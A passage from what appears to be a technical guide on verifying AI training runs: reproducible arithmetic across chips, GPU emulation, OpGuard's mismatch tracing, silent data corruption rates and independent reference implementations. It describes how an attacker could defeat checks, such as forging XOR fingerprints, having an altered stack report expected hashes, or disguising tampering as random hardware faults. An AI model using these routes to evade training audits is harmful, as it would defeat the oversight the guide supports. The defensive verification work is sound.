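Donaghy and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the run's final hash "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". The original run and every replay go through RepOps, which their paper describes as proprietary. If RepOps contained the altered kernel from the earlier example, a processor, a MacBook and an H100 would all multiply the layer's gradient by 1.001, and every hash would match.

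Gensyn accidentally introduced a fault of this kind in an earlier attempt at the run, when the 8-bit version of its attention kernel returned zero for all the query gradients. The team investigated because the overall size of the gradient began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens. A replay with the same kernel would have reproduced the zeros exactly, so comparing hashes could not have revealed the fault.

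A match still shows that, for the replayed steps, the published data, in the published order and with the published settings, leads from one checkpoint to the next when RepOps does the arithmetic. If Gensyn had added secret training examples, skipped a step or edited the weights, the hashes would differ. A replay on a CPU or an Apple GPU also doesn't use NVIDIA's driver, compiler or chips, or the cluster's network, so a fault in any of these that changed the results would cause a mismatch. A fault found only in the NVIDIA version of a RepOps operation would also cause one.

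This evidence covers only the segments that someone has replayed. The run has 810 segments between checkpoints, including a short one at the end, and Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will together replay them all. Even if every segment matched, the published data could still contain planted examples.

Publishing the RepOps source would let outsiders look for faults in it. An exact description of every rounding step would be even more useful, because another team could write its own version from it. If the two versions agreed bit for bit, any remaining fault would have to be in the description or in both teams' code.

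### ReproFuse

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes ReproFuse, a system that uses the same arithmetic across GPU architectures. It covers only the linear layers (the multiplications by weight matrices) of a model that is generating text, and only on NVIDIA GPUs.

ReproFuse avoids the matrix units and uses the GPU's ordinary 32-bit fused multiply-add instruction, which follows the floating-point standard on every NVIDIA generation. RepOps forbids that instruction, but either approach works if it is the same on every chip. ReproFuse also chooses its kernel settings from the matrix shapes alone, without timing anything. In a test on three GPUs, an autotuner picked the same settings on all three for only three of nine shapes. ReproFuse splits long sums at fixed points, and a second kernel adds the parts in a fixed order.

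ReproFuse gave identical bits across three generations of GPU (an A100, an L40S and an H100) in all seven test cases. The researchers ran the same cases through LayerCast, an earlier method that also computes in 32 bits but leaves the multiplication to NVIDIA's library. LayerCast did not give the same bits on all three GPUs in any of the cases, and wherever two GPUs disagreed, 88% to 99% of the entries differed.

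ReproFuse generated text 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but this is weak evidence of its speed in training. A GPU generating text spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so doing without the matrix units doesn't slow it much, but training keeps those units busy, and avoiding them would slow it far more. ReproFuse also lacks a backward pass and leaves attention to other software.

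The same experiments produced a false alarm. One model's prompt template included the current date, so when the tests ran past midnight, different GPUs received different prompts. The answers diverged on up to 37.6% of prompts, which looked like a hardware difference. The researchers had to hold the date constant before they could compare the chips.

### Imitating one chip on another

With emulation, the original run can keep its fast kernels and matrix units. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the results of NVIDIA's matrix units on an ordinary processor, and the auditor needs to know only which GPU the original run used.

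To find out how a unit rounds, researchers gave it sums with known answers. In one test, the products are 1, −1 and a small power of two. The first two cancel, so the result should equal the third. On GPUs of the A100's generation, the result is correct when the third product is 2⁻²⁴ but zero when it is 2⁻²⁵, which shows where the unit cuts off digits.

The researchers use another test to find the order of addition. They put huge values that cancel into some positions and tiny values into the rest. If the result is the same as with zeros in place of the huge values, the unit must add those positions together before it adds anything else. GPUs of the A100's generation add the running total and the first eight products, then the other eight. GPUs of the H100's generation add all 16 products and the running total at once.

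Badash and colleagues built these rules into a simulator and compared it with real GPUs on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 blocks, and every bit matched. Other groups have reached similar accuracy for more chips. Xie and colleagues tested each instruction on more than a million random inputs and found differences only in the codes that some instructions return for invalid results. Khattak and Mikaitis checked their models on ten million random values, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends their software to AMD GPUs from the MI100 to the MI300X.

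Emulation is very slow. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, Hawkeye took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which an H100 can do in well under a millisecond. A typical Open-1B training step needs roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, counting six per token for each of the 1.35 billion weights used in matrix multiplications. Hawkeye performs about 3 billion operations a second on that processor, so one step would take about five months. Badash and colleagues describe their code as a baseline and suggest an integer version that runs on GPUs. They also argue that an auditor can tolerate a slow replay because it has to happen only once.

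### From one instruction to a whole model

Reproducing the same bits requires matching the library as well as the matrix unit, because the library decides how to combine the results of many instructions. In one of Hawkeye's examples, the four products 65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001 add up to 0 on an L40S and to 0.0020 on an A100. Yet Hawkeye found that the matrix units in these two generations add in the same way. The A100 probably used a kernel that grouped the products differently, so that the large ones cancelled first.

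Cankaya built an emulator that also copies the kernel choices of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. It runs on a CPU and reproduces the forward pass of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. For exponentials and similar functions, Cankaya recorded the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input. Cankaya could not work out how cuBLAS picks kernels, so the emulator looks up each matrix shape in a catalogue of the kernels cuBLAS picks on each GPU.

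The emulator matched every intermediate value in the model's feed-forward layers on four kinds of NVIDIA GPU. In an attention layer with 4,000 tokens of text, it matched all 71 million values compared. Matching required no deterministic settings in the original program, but it did require a record of the GPU model, the software versions, the batch sizes and the division of work among GPUs. In a separate test on A100s, going from version 11.8 of NVIDIA's CUDA software to version 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

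Researchers can also reconstruct the library's choices as code. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes Triton kernels that match cuBLAS bit for bit on the H100 and two newer NVIDIA GPUs, except in cases affected by a cuBLAS bug that the researchers found while working out how the library adds. The kernels run at full speed on the GPU, so they replace the library but still depend on the chip and its driver.

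Neither project covers a whole training step. Cankaya's emulator has no backward pass, does not add gradients across GPUs, and cannot predict the output of a kernel that uses atomic additions. A developer could use it today to check the forward pass from a saved checkpoint, though Cankaya estimates that emulation takes at least ten times as much compute as the plain arithmetic.

An emulator could reveal an altered kernel, because it copies the order of the kernel's additions without running the kernel's code. If the real kernel also multiplied its result by 1.001, their results would differ. Tampering in the chip is harder to find, because researchers learn a chip's arithmetic by testing it. If every chip of that type had the same alteration and it affected ordinary inputs, the researchers would take it for normal rounding and build it into the emulator. A million random tests would probably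 miss an alteration that acted only on a rare input. The emulator would then give the unaltered answer for that input, and a replay that included it would show a mismatch.

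## Finding the first mismatch and deciding what caused it

When a replay does not match the original run, almost every number computed after the first error differs too. The developer therefore looks for the earliest mismatch, which is closest to the cause, and then works out whether a failing chip, a bug or an attacker produced it.

Zhou and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and ByteDance, built OpGuard to find the earliest mismatch and presented it at OSDI, a computer systems conference, in July 2026. They built it for accidental faults. A developer looking for tampering can follow the same procedure but needs a stronger kind of fingerprint.

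### Five days on one kernel

The faulty embedding kernel from earlier sections was part of a ByteDance run that trained a model on images and text, using about a thousand GPUs. An embedding is a table with one row of numbers for each token. The kernel computed the gradient for that table and had a race condition, meaning its result could depend on which thread finished first. The race affected only a few rows, and only when rare patterns of tokens appeared.

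At step 3080, the kernel wrote wrong values into a few rows of the gradient on one GPU. The loss for that step was correct because the forward pass had already finished. At step 3081, the forward pass read the damaged rows, and the loss differed from that of a correct run by 0.00001. The gradient norm differed by less than 0.000002.

An alert on the gradient norm eventually flagged the run. Engineers spent five days repeating experiments, changing settings and swapping kernels. Each time they reran the job, the symptom appeared at a different step and layer. They focused on the forward pass, where the symptom appeared, but the error had occurred in the previous step's backward pass. Finding the kernel with OpGuard took about 15 minutes.

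### The procedure

OpGuard compares a suspect run with a reference run in five stages.

1. Choose boundaries that both runs share. A boundary is a point where one operation of the model hands its result to the next, such as the output of a linear layer or an attention block. Comparing once per training step would be too coarse to locate a fault. Comparing every temporary array would be too fine, because two kernels for the same operation may create different ones. But any correct program has to produce the output of each attention block. To find the boundaries, OpGuard runs both programs for a few steps, traces which lines of Python start work on the chips, and ignores lines that belong to compilers or vendor libraries.

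2. Fix avoidable variation. OpGuard applies the deterministic settings described earlier. It deliberately leaves the timing of threads alone, because a correct kernel gives the same result whatever the timing, so any variation that remains points to a fault. If the two runs split their layers over different numbers of GPUs, OpGuard can make every GPU carry out the whole calculation, so that no sum is divided.

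3. Fingerprint the inputs and outputs. Before and after each operation, a small kernel reads the array and reduces it to 32 bits. The log also records the operation's name, the array's shape and number format, the GPU and the time. Saving the arrays themselves would slow training about 3,000-fold. With fingerprints, a step takes 1.25 to 1.45 times as long in the default mode, which skips some trusted operations, and up to 1.95 times as long when OpGuard covers everything.

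4. Align the two logs. The entries rarely line up one for one. In a mixture-of-experts layer, for example, one run might log "dispatch, normalize, experts, combine", while the other runs the experts earlier and merges the normalization with a change of number format. Comparing the second entry in each log would then give a false mismatch. OpGuard looks for operations that are unambiguous in both logs, here "dispatch" and "combine", and uses them to cut the logs into short windows. Within each window it finds the best pairing that keeps the entries in order. The experts pair up, and the normalization stays unpaired.

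5. Report the first boundary that differs. OpGuard goes through the pairs from the beginning and stops at the first one whose fingerprints disagree. It confirms the mismatch by comparing the two arrays byte by byte, then shows the engineer the operation, the GPU and the line of code.

If an operation's inputs match but its outputs differ, the fault is inside that operation. If the inputs already differ, the cause lies between the last match and this operation, in code that OpGuard did not cover. This happened with the embedding kernel, because an early version of OpGuard did not cover kernels that PyTorch launches automatically in the backward pass. OpGuard instead reported the next operation that read the damaged table. The engineers needed one more line of code to confirm that the gradient was at fault, and one more test to find the kernel.

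### Results at ByteDance

More than 15 engineering teams at ByteDance use OpGuard, on jobs of up to 512 accelerators. Zhou and colleagues report on all 20 production failures that engineers escalated to it. In every case, the first mismatch was inside the faulty kernel or in the first operation to use its output. Thirteen of the 20 mismatches appeared at the first training step, and the latest at step 4,955.

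In the eleven cases with reliable records, diagnosis by hand took between four hours and 14 days, or about 52 days in total. Engineers estimated 5 to 30 minutes per case with OpGuard, or just under two hours in total. Those estimates cover only reading and confirming the result, not replaying the two runs, so the real saving is smaller.

The 14-day case was a hardware fault that looked like a software bug. A chip produced one wrong bit in an array that assigns tokens to specialized subnetworks, so a token went to the wrong subnetwork. About 30 operations later, the program crashed in unrelated code because two arrays had different sizes. OpGuard identified the operation that had produced the wrong bit, and the engineers spent most of their 30 minutes stress-testing the chip to confirm that it was faulty.

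When a team first uses OpGuard with a new model or type of chip, it typically also reports 2 to 10 harmless differences in places such as unused padding, scratch memory and performance counters. An engineer can dismiss each one in two or three minutes and add a one-line rule to ignore it in future. After this setup, OpGuard raised no false alarms in the 20 cases. A developer looking for tampering should have a second person review those rules, because a rule that ignores an array will also hide any tampering with it.

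A separate mode runs alongside production training, checks only the data that chips exchange, and slows training by about 1% at most. It found 21 machines with silent data corruption, all of which had passed the chip makers' health checks before the job started. Stress tests later confirmed the faults.

### What happens with a tolerance

Zhou and colleagues removed parts of OpGuard one at a time and counted how many of the 20 faults each reduced version still traced to the same operation as the full version.

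| Change to OpGuard | Faults traced to the same operation |
|---|---|
| No determinism controls, tolerance of 0.00001 | 10 of 20 |
| No determinism controls, tolerance of 0.001 | 7 of 20 |
| Sum of the values as the fingerprint | 14 of 20 |
| 40 boundaries chosen by hand | 2 of 20 |
| Tracing that makes the GPUs wait | 16 of 20 |

Without the determinism controls, the test needed a tolerance for harmless rounding differences. Even with the stricter tolerance, it pinpointed only half as many faults as it had with the controls. For some of the others, it reported the wrong operation. TTrace, an earlier tool that also relies on a tolerance, detected 11 of the 20 faults and narrowed each to an average of about 46 kernels.

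No single tolerance suits a whole model. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in the scores from which a model picks its next token, but the same difference in a normalization constant could indicate a serious bug. A sum is a poor fingerprint because it stays the same if one value rises by 0.1 and another falls by 0.1.

The last row of the table shows that measuring a run can change it. When the tracer made the GPUs wait, four of the faults stopped occurring because the wait changed the timing they depended on. Hardware faults can behave this way too. *SDCs in the Wild* describes tests in which detailed monitoring lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs and caused invalid results that had not occurred before. A developer who adds heavy monitoring after seeing a mismatch may therefore make the mismatch disappear.

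### Two open-source failures

Zhou and colleagues also tried OpGuard on ten reported problems in open-source training software. It located eight of them, including four long-standing ones that earlier discussions had explained wrongly or incompletely.

In the other two cases, the fault occurred before the two runs reached any operation that OpGuard could compare. In one, the library mentioned earlier prepared the model's inputs incorrectly. In the other, DeepSpeed, a training library, took an extra step while setting up the optimizer, and OpGuard could report only that the loss differed. Tampering with start-up code or data preparation would be equally hard to locate this way. A developer can cover this gap by comparing the prepared inputs, the starting weights and the optimizer state before the first training step.

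### Why an XOR fingerprint does not stop an attacker

OpGuard fingerprints an array by splitting it into 32-bit words and combining them all with XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Each bit of the fingerprint therefore records only whether the number of 1s in that position was odd or even.

Two equal changes cancel. The table shows this with an array of two 4-bit words.

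| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0101 | 0011 | 0110 |
| First bit of word 1 flipped | **1**101 | 0011 | **1**110 |
| First bit of both words flipped | **1**101 | **1**011 | 0110 |

The fingerprint changes if the first bit of one number is flipped, but not if the first bits of two numbers are flipped. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, that bit holds the sign, so an attacker could turn two gradients of 0.2 and 0.7 into −0.2 and −0.7 without changing the fingerprint. Swapping two rows of an array also leaves it unchanged.

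An attacker can change any number of values and then restore the original fingerprint by adjusting one more word, perhaps in unused padding. The attacker finds the adjustment by XORing the old and new fingerprints, which takes a single instruction. A 64-bit fingerprint of the same kind has the same weakness.

XOR works well for detecting accidental errors. A random error leaves a 32-bit fingerprint unchanged about once in 4.3 billion cases, and Zhou and colleagues saw no such match in millions of trials. They did find one non-random case, in a model that stored two identical embedding tables whose contributions to the fingerprint cancelled out. They describe XOR as a lightweight fingerprint rather than a cryptographic hash, and chose it because it is fast enough to run at many boundaries. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, made a similar choice for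 AEGIS, another ByteDance system, which looks for faulty GPUs during training.

### What a secure fingerprint needs

The fingerprint has to be a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, to resist an attacker. SHA-256 turns any amount of data into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output. The hash also depends on the order of the data, so swapping two rows changes it. The hashed data should include the array's name, shape, number format and training step. Otherwise an attacker could reuse a valid hash from another step.

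Cryptographic hashes take longer to compute than XOR, so using them at every boundary would slow the run further. A reasonable compromise is to use XOR at the many boundaries inside a step, to help locate faults, and a cryptographic hash for the checkpoints, to determine whether two runs agree.

Even a strong hash is unreliable if the stack under suspicion computes it. An altered framework could calculate the correct gradient, hash it, and then change the gradient before the optimizer uses it. If the attacker knows the expected hash, the framework could report that hash instead of computing one. The developer should copy the saved checkpoint to a separate, trusted machine and compute the hash there with independently obtained software. That machine should also store and compare the hashes, so that nobody with access to the training cluster can edit the record.

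An altered stack could save a clean checkpoint and continue training with different weights in memory. But those weights can affect the released model only if they or their effects appear in a later checkpoint. A trusted replay from the clean checkpoint would not reproduce that later checkpoint, so the hashes would differ there.

### How often hardware causes a mismatch

Faulty hardware will probably produce some wrong results in any large run. Meta (2025) attributes such silent data corruption largely to silicon defects and notes that it can go unnoticed for long periods because tracing an error to a particular device takes extensive engineering.

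Different companies report fairly similar rates of silent data corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* cites Meta's experience of training on 16,000 GPUs, where hardware failed about every 2.78 hours and silent corruption caused roughly 1.4% of those failures, or about one every eight days. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini runs had a case every week or two. At ByteDance, Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days, and a run of 2.1 million GPU-hours, the amount used to train OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, would have about one in total.

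These figures count only cases that someone noticed. Of the 18 incidents at ByteDance, only three caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss. The rate also depends on how well the operator maintains the cluster. Thirteen of the incidents came in the first half of the period and five in the second, after ByteDance had begun removing the faulty GPUs.

A machine that passes a hardware test may still be defective. In the evaluation in *SDCs in the Wild*, the vendor's diagnostic tools caught only 30% of the defective GPUs, because many faults appear only with particular kernels and input values. Faults can also develop with age. About a quarter of them appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared around a year later.

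Watching for odd values during training catches only some of these errors. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught 78% of the faults injected into 100,000 elements of an array in one model and 86% in another. For faults in only ten elements, it caught 41% and 43%. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. According to *SDCs in the Wild*, the comparison showed that a model's weights can drift a long way while its loss curve looks normal.

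Most suspicious steps turn out not to involve hardware faults. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. In a run of 100,000 steps, that would mean 250 repeats and 15 confirmed faults.

There is no comparable rate for tampering, because very few cases are on record. Software faults are common. Of the 20 failures that ByteDance's engineers investigated with OpGuard, 18 came from software or its configuration and two from hardware. A developer who finds a mismatch should therefore expect a failing chip or an ordinary bug, but still collect evidence that could reveal tampering.

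### Tracing a mismatch to its cause

Before testing anything, the developer should save both versions of the mismatched array, the checkpoint, the logs and copies of the installed software. Reinstalling a package to fix the problem destroys the evidence. The developer should also confirm that both runs had the same inputs and settings.

Each later test changes one more thing: first the machine, then the build, then a single component. The order matters because whether a hardware fault shows up can depend on which kernel is running. If the developer swaps the kernel first on a machine with a failing GPU, the mismatch may disappear, leading the developer to blame the kernel instead of the GPU.

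#### Repeat on the same machine

If the mismatch does not recur on a rerun, the likely causes are a brief hardware error, an intermittent fault or a race condition, although a planted change that acts at random would look the same. If every rerun gives the same wrong result, the cause could be a permanent hardware defect, an ordinary bug or a planted change.

A few clean repeats are only weak evidence that the hardware is sound. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew was faulty, and only one run went wrong. If a fault appears in 2% of runs, the chance that it appears in none of n runs is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for 10 runs, 36% for 50 and about 5% for 150. The rarest fault in *SDCs in the Wild* appeared in one replay in 100 million, so no practical number of repeats could rule it out.

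#### Change the machine

The developer next runs the same software on other machines. When Adept, an AI company, suspected that one of its machines was miscalculating, it ran the same deterministic job on every machine and waited for one to produce a different result. One did within 1,000 seconds.

ByteDance's SDCHunter, the replay tool described in *SDCs in the Wild*, does this for a whole cluster. It divides the machines into two groups that process the same data and compares fingerprints where one stage of the model passes its results to the next. If the two groups disagree and there is no majority, it adds a third group on spare machines. It then treats the majority as correct, which is sensible for hardware faults because separate chips rarely fail in exactly the same way. But the vote cannot reveal a tampered library that every machine loads.

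If only one machine differs, the most likely cause is its hardware. Somebody could also have altered the software on that machine alone, so the developer should compare hashes of its driver and libraries with those of other machines. If the hashes match, the developer can move the GPU to another machine to see whether the fault follows it. Restarting the machine is a poor test. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that passed every diagnostic after a restart and showed the same fault a month later.

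If every machine gives the same unexpected result, the cause is something they share, such as the software, the data or the recipe. Automatic tools can be misleading here. NVIDIA's *Resiliency* documents an experimental feature, off by default, that reruns a step when the loss is invalid or, optionally, when it jumps. The first rerun is on the same GPU and, if the result is the same, the second is on a different one. If the second GPU also gives that result, the tool logs "Correct result (but possible Application error)", and it would log this even if the cause were a planted change in a shared library.

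#### Change the build

The developer compiles the same version of the source code on a trusted machine instead of using the downloaded file. If the mismatch remains, the cause is probably in the source code or in something both builds use, such as the driver. If the rebuilt version gives the expected result, the downloaded file differs from the source in a way that affects the result.

Such a difference could come from tampering, a damaged download, a compiler bug, or a compiler setting that changes the rounding. The developer can detect a damaged download by comparing the file's hash with the one its publisher lists. If the package builds reproducibly, the developer can also rule out compiler settings.

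#### Change one component

If the cause is still unclear, the developer replaces individual parts, such as a kernel library, the compiler or the driver, starting with the one that runs the operation at the first mismatch. Testing that operation on its own, with the input saved from the run, helps because nothing earlier in the step can affect the result.

A replacement may round differently and so produce a new mismatch. The developer can compare both results with a third calculation in higher precision. Rounding errors usually fall on both sides of the higher-precision result, whereas the altered kernel from the earlier example is always off by the same proportion.

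When many parts could have caused the mismatch, the developer can replace half of the remaining candidates in each test. If one of 16 parts is responsible, four tests are enough to find it. The method can fail if the mismatch occurs only when two parts act together. Even when replacing a part removes the mismatch, the developer knows only that the old part was involved, because a correct library can still fail when another program passes it bad data.

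#### Inspect the source

By now the developer should have a short piece of code to read. The aim is to find the mechanism that explains the exact bits that differed. A race between threads, a missing transpose or an array that nobody set to zero would explain a mismatch as a bug. Code that changes a gradient only when a particular token appears would need a good reason to be there. If the source code is clean but the compiled file gives the wrong result, the developer has to examine the file itself.

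The table shows how three different causes would typically behave in these tests.

| Test | Failing GPU | Embedding kernel with a race | Kernel file altered to multiply by 1.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat on the same machine | Often varies | Varies with timing | Same wrong result |
| Change the machine | Correct | Still varies | Same wrong result |
| Rebuild from source | No reliable effect | Still varies | Correct |
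| Replace the kernel | May hide the fault | Correct | Correct |
| Read the source | No error | Shows the race | No error, but the file does not match |

### Why a mismatch does not show intent

A bitwise comparison can show what changed but not why. If a kernel lacks an instruction that makes threads wait for one another, it produces the same errors whether a programmer forgot the instruction or an attacker left it out on purpose. The race in PyTorch's embedding kernel went unnoticed for seven years, so an attacker could reasonably expect a similar fault to pass as a mistake.

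Software and hardware faults can also look alike. AEGIS once raised an alarm that looked like hardware corruption, but Lei and colleagues traced it to a bug in the training framework, which had read invalid data and then written outside an array. *SDCs in the Wild* describes the reverse case. Engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and a defective GPU made the loss jump in six of them, at different steps. An attacker could produce much the same pattern with code that acts at random, and the operator might discard a healthy GPU and keep the altered software.

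Evidence of intent has to come from outside the computation. The developer can check who made the change, whether anyone reviewed it, whether the account used to make it was compromised, and whether the code behaves differently when it detects a test. A compiled file that does not match its published source is a strong warning, although a careless release can also cause the mismatch. A trigger with no technical purpose is harder to explain as an accident.

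The developer can protect the model before knowing whether the mismatch was deliberate. Whatever the cause, the developer should restart the training run from the last checkpoint that a trusted replay has confirmed, without the suspect machine or component. A security team can then use the saved files to work out who changed what, which may take weeks.

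## Building and using an independent reference implementation

Swapping one component at a time works if the developer has a trusted replacement for each. An independent reference implementation replaces almost everything at once with a second program that carries out the same training step. The two programs' results differ slightly even when neither contains a fault, unless both follow exactly the same rounding rules, as Gensyn's software does on different chips. The developer has to keep the two programs separate and be able to tell small faults from rounding differences.

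### What independence requires

Two frameworks with completely different source code can still have a lot in common:

- **Libraries.** On NVIDIA GPUs, both PyTorch and JAX use cuBLAS for many matrix multiplications and NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, for collectives.
- **Compiler, driver and chip.** Both frameworks can also generate kernels with Triton, and both run on NVIDIA's driver.
- **Inputs.** Both may read the same data files and use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.
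- **Authors.** An engineer who writes both versions, or reads one before writing the other, can repeat the same misunderstanding.
- **Delivery.** If one package server or build machine supplies both programs, an attacker who controls it can alter both.

Writing a second framework from scratch is a lot of work, but several already exist. The computer scientist Regehr made the same point about C, which has dozens of independent compilers. The table ranks five pairings from most overlap to least.

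| Suspect run | Reference | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch on many NVIDIA GPUs | PyTorch on one NVIDIA GPU | Framework, most kernels, compiler, driver, chip, inputs |
| PyTorch on NVIDIA GPUs | JAX on NVIDIA GPUs | cuBLAS, NCCL, part of the compiler, driver, chip, inputs |
| PyTorch on NVIDIA GPUs | PyTorch on AMD GPUs | Most framework code, source code of some kernels, inputs |
| PyTorch on NVIDIA GPUs | JAX on Google's TPUs | Inputs, some general-purpose libraries, possibly authors |
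| PyTorch on NVIDIA GPUs | A new program on an ordinary processor | Data, recipe, possibly authors |

PyTorch for AMD chips is less independent of the NVIDIA version than the different hardware suggests, because its build process automatically translates much of the NVIDIA source code and AMD's communication library began as a port of NVIDIA's NCCL. JAX on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, is the most independent of these references that can still run at production speed. A new program run on a CPU has even less in common with the suspect run, but is practical only for single layers, small models or a few steps.

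The developer can check how much code the two programs share by listing the library files that each one loads and comparing their hashes. A profiler can also list the kernels that each one runs. Exact agreement between two frameworks suggests that they share kernels, because different kernels usually round differently. Zhou and colleagues matched runs in DeepSpeed and in ByteDance's own training software bit for bit, so the two programs were probably calling many of the same kernels. Sharing kernels makes it easier to find a bug in the code around them, but the comparison would not reveal an altered kernel that both programs use.

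### Diverse double-compiling

An imperfect second tool can still give an exact answer, as it does in a test for compiler tampering. An altered compiler can insert hidden code into the programs it builds, including new copies of itself, so using it to rebuild itself from clean source code doesn't remove the alteration. Ken Thompson described this attack in 1984, and David A. Wheeler later developed a test for it called diverse double-compiling.

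Suppose compiler A is under suspicion and was built by compiling its own source code with itself, and T is a compiler from somewhere else.

1. Compile A's source code with T. The resulting program, A1, contains different machine instructions from A, because T translates code differently, but it should behave the same way.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with A1, to get A2.
3. Compare A2 with A. If both A and A1 are correct translations of the same source code, they produce the same output from the same input, so A2 and A should match bit for bit.

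If A contains hidden code that copies itself, A2 will lack that code and the files will differ. T can have faults, as long as it does not contain the same hidden code. The test also requires compilers that give repeatable output. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that code.

A developer can use this test on an open-source compiler before building the reference. NVIDIA does not publish the source code of the program that produces its GPUs' final instructions, so outsiders cannot test it this way. The method also does not carry over directly to training, because two correct training programs usually round differently, whereas two correct compiled copies of a compiler give identical output.

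### Separately written programs can fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether failures really are independent. At two universities, 27 students wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version passed 200 random tests before the main trial of one million tests. If the failure rates are p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected number of tests on which at least two of N versions fail is

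n × (1 − P₀ − P₁)

Here n is the number of tests, P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N) is the chance that no version fails, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. For the students' programs, the formula gives about 127, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), but the actual number was 1,255. Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests, but on two tests eight programs failed at once.

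About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. The cosine of 0.001 radians is 0.9999995, which rounds to 1, the cosine of zero, at six digits. Knight and Leveson attributed this mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, not to the specification. Training code has many places where programmers can make similar mistakes.

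These results apply more to accidental bugs than to tampering. Two teams can make the same mistake by chance, but altering cuBLAS does not also alter Google's TPU software. To evade detection, an attacker would have to compromise both stacks or imitate a common mistake that the reference might already contain.

Testing cannot settle whether two programs are independent enough. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that extremely reliable programs fail independently. If two programs fail together on one input in a billion, the developer would need billions of tests to see it. The list of components the programs share is therefore better evidence of independence than a long record of agreement.

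### Second versions written by AI

Students in the 1986 experiment spent an average of about 48 hours each reading the specification, then writing and debugging the program. A second version now takes much less work to write with AI coding agents, but it isn't necessarily independent of the first.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. On 429 of a million further tests, at least two of these programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

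Changing the language or the agent didn't remove the overlap. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of 158 pairs written by different agents.

The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The circle through all three can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), it has a radius of 5.05, while the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1.

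A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. In every remaining failure, at least two of the three programs were wrong on the same input, so the vote could not correct the error.

The experiment covered one small geometry problem, with one program for each combination, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. However, training code gives AI models more opportunity to copy existing code. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible reason for correlated failures, and the source code of the main frameworks is public. An agent that writes an attention layer may reproduce PyTorch's version from memory, including its mistakes. It may also import the suspect library.

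The developer can reduce this risk by giving the agent a mathematical description instead of the suspect source code, blocking package downloads, and checking which libraries the finished program loads. Using models from different companies may also help, though the experiment suggests it is not enough.

It is also useful to test the reference against something other than another program. A gradient, for example, should match the change in the loss when a weight w moves slightly in each direction:

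gradient ≈ (loss(w + h) − loss(w − h)) / 2h

If the loss is L(w) = w³ and w = 2, the correct gradient is 12. With h = 0.01, the central-difference formula (L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h gives (8.120601 − 7.880599) / 0.02 = 12.0001. This tests the backward pass without needing a second implementation of it, but the forward pass has to be correct.

### Comparing two implementations

1. **Write the reference for clarity.** It should run on one device if possible, with simple operations and 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The author should work from the written recipe, not the suspect code. The recipe has to settle details that programs handle differently. GELU, a function common in language models, has an exact form and an approximate one, which give 0.84134 and 0.84119 for an input of 1. If the two programs use different forms, the result can look like tampering. Zhou and colleagues traced one long-standing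 mismatch between two training systems to different rules for which tokens count towards the loss.

2. **Load the same checkpoint into both.** PyTorch stores a linear layer's weights with one row per output, whereas JAX libraries usually use one column per output. The developer therefore has to convert the checkpoint, and can test the converter by converting the weights back and checking that every bit is the same.

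3. **Load the same batch.** Both programs should receive the same token numbers. Separately, the developer should run the original text through a second tokenizer. Token numbers are integers, so they have to match exactly.

4. **Compare the forward pass layer by layer.** Both versions of a layer should get the same input. An error in layer 3 then cannot affect the test of layer 4. The developer should also run both whole models without interference, because some faults appear only when layers run together.

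5. **Compare the gradients.** Both versions of each layer receive the same incoming gradient, and the developer compares the gradients they compute for their weights and inputs.

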